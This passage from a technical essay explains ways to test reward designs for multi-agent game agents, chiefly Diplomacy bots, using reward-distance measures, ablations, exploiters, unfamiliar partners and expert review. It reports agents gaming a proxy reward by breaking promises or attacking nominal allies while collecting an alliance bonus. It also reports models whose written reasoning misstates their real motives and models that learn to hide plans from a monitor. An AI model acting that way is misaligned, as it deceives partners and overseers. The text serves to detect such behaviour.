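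At $q=0.8$, loyalty earns 1.2 more centres than average and keeps 2.5 more agreements, while betrayal falls below average by the same amounts. After scaling, the reward for centres and the reward for agreements are both (0.71, −0.71), so the distance between them is 0. At $q=0.3$, loyalty earns 0.8 fewer centres than average, the reward for centres becomes (−0.71, 0.71), and the distance is 2, the largest possible. The distance changes because the opponents stopped punishing betrayal, even though both reward functions are the same as before.

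EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment responds, which helps a little, but the sample used to compute it still has to include what the agents will do after training. Neither measure predicts which equilibrium several learners will reach. Skalse and colleagues leave multi-agent games to future work, and *A Category Theoretic Approach to Approximate Game Theory* (2025) sketches a distance between whole games but leaves the full treatment for later.

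For now, a designer can compute the distance against several fixed groups of opponents, such as trusting players, punishers and agents that imitate humans, and treat the largest distance as a warning. Both measures also need a second reward for comparison. If the designer forgot to specify that the agent should be honest, both rewards will lack that requirement and the distance won't reveal the omission.

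### Removing one term and retraining

Once training starts, the designer can find out what each part of a reward does by removing it and comparing the results. *ARMS* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, testing automatically generated shaping rewards against no shaping and against ordinary potential-based shaping in several games where rewards are rare.

Checking a reward with two terms means training agents with both terms, with each one alone, and with one of them at double weight. Each version needs several runs from different random starts, since agents trained on the same reward can settle on different conventions. Removing a term also shrinks the total reward, which can itself change how the agent plays. If training penalizes the agent for departing from human play, halving its reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty, so it may play more like people for that reason alone.

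A reward term can matter early in training but have no effect later. Suppose two hunters earn 4 each for catching a stag together and 0 for trying alone, while hunting hare always earns 2. Hunting stag is better only if the partner does so more than half the time. If learners start by hunting stag 40% of the time, they will drift towards hare. An extra point for hunting stag lowers the threshold to 25%, so they drift towards stag instead, and they will stay there if the designer later removes the extra point. Removing it only at the end of training would therefore wrongly suggest that it did nothing. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012) describes this as shaping the basins of attraction, meaning the starting points from which learners reach each equilibrium.

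Even a potential-based term can reward a player for doing nothing. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns about changing the potential halfway through training when the algorithm reuses stored moves. Say a player holds three centres throughout a move, and the designer later doubles the potential from one point per centre to two. If the program recalculates only the potential after the move, the player earns 6 − 3 = 3 points without gaining a centre. Recalculating the potential before the move as well avoids this.

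### Tracking behaviour as well as score

A score can rise while the behaviour the designer cares about gets worse, as with DipNet's support orders. Anthony and colleagues measured several of their agents' behaviours over the first ten years of 1,000 games per network. They counted two powers as in conflict if either moved into a province the other occupied or a centre the other owned, or helped another power do so. The *peace proportion* is the share of neighbouring pairs that aren't in conflict on a given turn. The *peace correlation* measures how well conflict on one turn predicts conflict on the next.

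Their own training method made the agents less peaceful but kept the agents' relations about as steady from turn to turn. Training with A2C, the algorithm DipNet used, lowered both the peace proportion and the correlation between turns. The correlation helps identify unreliable allies, since an agent that reconsiders its friendships every turn could have a normal peace proportion but a very low correlation.

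Anthony and colleagues count support as successful if the other player makes the matching move, whereas the DipNet study counted it as effective only if it decided the result. Two allies who support each other in an empty province would score well on the first measure but poorly on the second. A designer should track both, along with the share of promises kept, and should decide before training what change in these measures would be unacceptable.

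### Best response policy iteration

Best response policy iteration, Anthony and colleagues' method for training agents, has a central step that also works as a test. The method starts with two networks trained on human games, one that suggests orders and one that estimates each player's expected score. The program searches for orders that beat the current policy, plays games with them, and trains the networks to predict the orders and the results. It then repeats the process with the new networks.

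An exact best response is out of reach in Diplomacy, so the search uses a *sampled best response*:

1. Draw $B$ sets of orders that the other six players might give, called base profiles.
2. Draw $C$ candidate sets of orders for the player itself.
3. Combine every candidate with every base profile, work out the next position, and ask the value network what it is worth.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest average.

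In symbols, the estimated value of candidate $c$ in position $s$ is

$$\hat Q(c)=\frac1B\sum_{k=1}^{B}v\big(T(s,(c,b_k))\big),$$

where $b_k$ is a base profile, $T$ gives the next position and $v$ its value. Imagine that moving to Burgundy is worth 0.26 to Germany if Italy attacks Marseilles and 0.14 if it doesn't, while staying in Munich is worth 0.20 or 0.18. If Italy attacks in three of four base profiles, moving averages 0.23 and staying 0.195. If it attacks in only one, moving averages 0.17 and staying 0.185. All candidates face the same base profiles, so none of them wins by a lucky draw.

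The researchers tried three main versions. Iterated best response (IBR) always responds to the latest policy. The other two imitate fictitious play. FPPI-1 trains its network to reproduce the average of all the best responses so far. FPPI-2 trains its network only on the newest best response, but draws the opponents from earlier versions of the agent. All six opponents come from the same version, so their strategies are compatible. In Blotto, replacing exact best responses with sampled ones also stopped IBR from cycling.

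### One against six, six against one

Anthony and colleagues compared two agents by putting one copy of the first among six copies of the second, then swapping the roles. The first test shows whether the first agent can do well as a newcomer in an established group, and the second shows whether a group of its copies can resist a newcomer. The table gives the single agent's average score in each test. An even share among the seven players is 14.3%.

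| Single agent | Six DipNet imitators | Six FPPI-1 | Six IBR | Six FPPI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet imitator | 14.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 0.8% |
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 14.4% | 7.4% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 20.3% | 12.9% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 22.4% | 13.8% | 12.7% |

By these figures, FPPI-2 was the worst of the three methods against DipNet, which imitates people, although the researchers say it had the best result of their methods against every opponent. FPPI-1 was the best against DipNet and the weakest against the other trained agents. Because an agent's rank depends on which agents it plays against, a designer who wants a partner for people should give most weight to the first column.

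Scores during training can also hide a cycle, in which each version beats its predecessor but not the version before that. To test for this, the researchers set up a game in which each of the seven players picks a saved version of the agent to play for it. The equilibrium put most of its probability on the newest version, whereas a cycle would have kept old versions worth picking. The fourth saved version of FPPI-2 was an exception to the steady improvement. It beat its predecessors but lost to later versions more heavily than those predecessors did, so it had probably learned a strategy that was easy to counter.

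All of these tests measure playing strength under one scoring rule. An agent that wins by breaking promises does well in them.

### Looking for an exploiter

A sampled best response can also play against six copies of a finished agent to exploit it. It draws its base profiles from the agent's own policy, so it can predict the other players' moves well.

Anthony and colleagues used two kinds of exploiter. The stronger kind drew its candidates partly from the agent and partly from human games, and used the agent's own value network. It won up to 48% of its games, and its best result hardly changed during training. The weaker kind used a value network from an unrelated training run and saw only a few samples, much like a person who has played the agent a few times. Against IBR, it gained 1 percentage point over an even share with one sample per decision, 6 with two and 13 with four. Against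 FPPI-1, it gained 26 points with four samples. Training made agents harder for the weaker kind to exploit.

How easily an agent can be exploited also depends on how randomly it plays. The agents were hardest to exploit at a moderate level of randomness, but most of the other tests ran them at a lower level, where they choose their most probable orders more often. A designer should run the exploiter at the level of randomness the agent will use.

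The 48% is a lower bound, because the exploiter looks only one turn ahead and a stronger one could do better. A low figure also wouldn't prove that the agents play well, because, as Anthony and colleagues note, agents could be hard to exploit just by following a fixed script and uniting against anyone who departs from it. The test uses a single exploiter, whereas *Welfare Diplomacy* tested pairs.

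An exploiter could be set to make the agent break as many agreements as possible, rather than to win. Its search for messages and orders that do this would find the situations in which the agent is disloyal. Adding the counterfactual test for deceptive offers would extend the search to suspicious proposals.

### Unfamiliar partners

Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, places an agent among background players it has never met. These players differ from copies of the agent, which share its habits, and from exploiters, which are designed to be hostile. The original version, described in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), has about 85 scenarios and uses trained programs as the background players. According to *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), the agents have already trained on the game, so only the social situation is new.

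*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that did the same for language models. In "resident" tests, copies of the agent are the majority and a few strangers join them. In "visitor" tests, the agent joins a majority of strangers. These correspond to six against one and one against six. In one scenario, which resembles Diplomacy, two villages have to negotiate an alliance against raiders.

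Twenty-five teams entered agents built around the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents averaged 0.43 in scenarios they hadn't seen, and only five clearly beat a simple baseline. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Several teams said their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the agents may have fitted those too closely, a problem that tests with strangers are meant to catch. The low scores are weak evidence about current models, since Gemma 2 dates from 2024.

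In most of the scenarios, everyone who cooperates can gain, so a good result doesn't show what the agent will do when only one ally can win. To test that in Diplomacy, a designer would need background players who betray their allies at 16 centres.

### Inferring the reward from play

If an agent's behaviour is puzzling, a designer can ask which reward would explain it. This is hard even with one agent, because many rewards fit the same behaviour, and it is harder with several.

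A designer can't learn from watching two loyal allies what either would do if the other left. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) gives an example in which two players always hunt stag together. In an ordinary stag hunt, a player whose partner switches to hare should switch too. But the paper gives two other rewards that explain the same behaviour equally well, and under both of them the player should keep hunting stag alone.

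One remedy is to estimate every reward that fits the data instead of picking one, an approach that *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (2026) applies to games. Freihaut and Ramponi's remedy is to study players who also receive a small reward for randomness. Such players sometimes choose worse actions, and the frequencies reveal how much worse they are. In a one-turn game where the reward for randomness has weight $\lambda$, the gap in value between two actions is

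$$Q(a)-Q(b)=\lambda\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, a player who hunts stag 90% of the time values stag about 0.22 more than hare. This gap holds only for the partner's current behaviour, and the designer has to know $\lambda$ to calculate it.

With a trained agent, it is easier to change the situation and watch how the agent responds, as Tran and Yu did with their cartels. The designer of a Diplomacy agent could copy a game, make one ally break its word, and see what the other ally does next.

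### Experts and stated reasoning

Expert players notice patterns that nobody has thought to measure, such as the way one version of Diplodocus seemed to reassess its alliances every turn. They can also disagree sharply about the same agent, so a designer should ask several experts without telling them which agent is which. Experts only have time to review some of the games, so they may never see a betrayal by an agent that betrays its allies once in 300 agreements.

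Language models can write out their reasons before acting, and these can also be checked. In *Welfare Diplomacy*, for example, GPT-4's stated concern about keeping up with France revealed a misunderstanding that its orders alone might not have shown. Smith and colleagues had a language model summarise the strategy in each team's code and compare it with what the agent did. They found agents that drifted away from their task or acted selfishly when their strategy called for something else.

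A model's statements can be a poor guide to its actions, though, as Jose and Stastny found in 2026 when they trained models to cheat on code. Models can also learn to disguise their plans if training penalises what they write, so the notes are more useful as a test than as part of the reward. To check whether the notes affect the model's orders, a designer can copy the game and change "Italy is my ally" to "Italy is about to attack" in the notes. If the orders stay the same, the written reason probably wasn't the real one.

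### A worked check

Suppose somebody proposes the following reward. An agent gets 1 point for each centre it gains, loses 1 for each centre it loses, and gets 0.1 points per turn for each standing alliance. As in the earlier example of such a bonus, a declared alliance stands until one of the players cancels it. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

**Payoffs.** A and B are allies with ten turns left, and A can take two centres from B.

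| What happens | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the alliance | 1 | 1 |
| A cancels it and stays at peace | 0 | 0 |
| A attacks, and nobody cancels | 3 | −1 |
| A attacks, and B cancels at once | 2 | −2 |

A does best by attacking, and B again has a reason to remain A's ally on paper.

In a small example game, two allies each choose to hold or attack every turn. Attacking a player who holds takes one centre from them. If both attack, the attacks bounce and no centre changes hands. Each player's reward is its change in centres plus a 0.1 bonus for being allied. If both hold or both attack, each earns 0.1. If only one attacks, it earns 1.1 and the other earns −0.9. Attacking always earns 1 point more than holding, so in equilibrium the allies attack each other every turn, gain no centres, and still collect the bonus.

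The designer could end the alliance automatically after any attack. With this rule, if the game has a 5% chance of ending after each turn, lasting peace at 0.1 points per turn is worth 0.1/0.05 = 2 points. That is more than the single point from a surprise attack, so peace can be an equilibrium. At a 20% chance, peace is worth only 0.5 points and is not an equilibrium. It is also not an equilibrium if the players know which turn is last, because both attack on that turn, so neither has a reason to preserve the alliance on the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn.

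The alliance bonus isn't potential-based, so Lu and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a potential that added 0.1 points per turn during an alliance would have to subtract 9.9 points for signing, which would cancel the incentive. The centre term, like DipNet's, ignores discounting and doesn't subtract the remaining potential when the game ends. To use a reward-distance measure such as EPIC or STARC, the designer would also have to write down the intended reward, perhaps the game score minus a penalty for each broken agreement, and compare the two rewards in games against both trusting and punishing opponents.

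**Training.** The first two checks rule out the original bonus, so only the revised one is worth training on. The designer trains agents on centres alone, the bonus alone, both, and both with the bonus doubled. An agent allied with all six others earns 0.6 points per turn, or 15 points in 25 turns, as much as it would get for growing from 3 centres to 18. If the bonus outweighs the reward for centres, the agents will probably declare alliances with everyone and hardly move. The designer should therefore track decisive support and the peace proportion among declared allies, as well as the number of alliances.

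Once an agent is trained, the designer should test it alone among six agents that never declare alliances, and then test one of those agents among six copies of it. The designer could also add an opponent that allies with everyone and attacks on the turn when it gains most. Games with unfamiliar players that cancel and re-declare alliances at random would show whether the trained agent responds to declarations or to moves. In copies of a game, the designer can force an ally to attack and see whether the agent defends itself, since it might hold back to avoid losing the bonus. Expert players could then judge whether anyone would want it as a partner.

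None of this shows whether the agent would mislead people outside the game. That requires a separate test, such as the conversations about faulty products that He and colleagues used. The table lists each check against the four kinds of divergence.

| Check | Score omits an aim | Agent exploits a proxy | Bad joint result | Habit carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs of a deal | Only if the designer looks for it | Yes, in chosen positions | Within one deal | No |
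| Small game | No | If the loophole survives shrinking | Yes | No |
| EPIC and STARC | Only if the other reward includes it | Yes, against fixed opponents | No | No |
| Removing a term | No | Yes, shows which term is responsible | Partly | No |
| Tracking behaviour | If somebody measures it | Yes | Yes | No |
| One against six, six against one, saved versions | No | No | Clashing conventions | No |
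| Exploiters | No | Only if they aim at more than winning | Only with several exploiters | No |
| Unfamiliar partners | Partly | Partly | Yes | To similar games only |
| Inferring the reward | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Expert review | Yes | If it shows in the games they see | Yes | No |
| Stated reasoning | Partly | If the model writes it down | Partly | Partly |
| Tests outside the game | No | No | No | Yes, in the situations tested |
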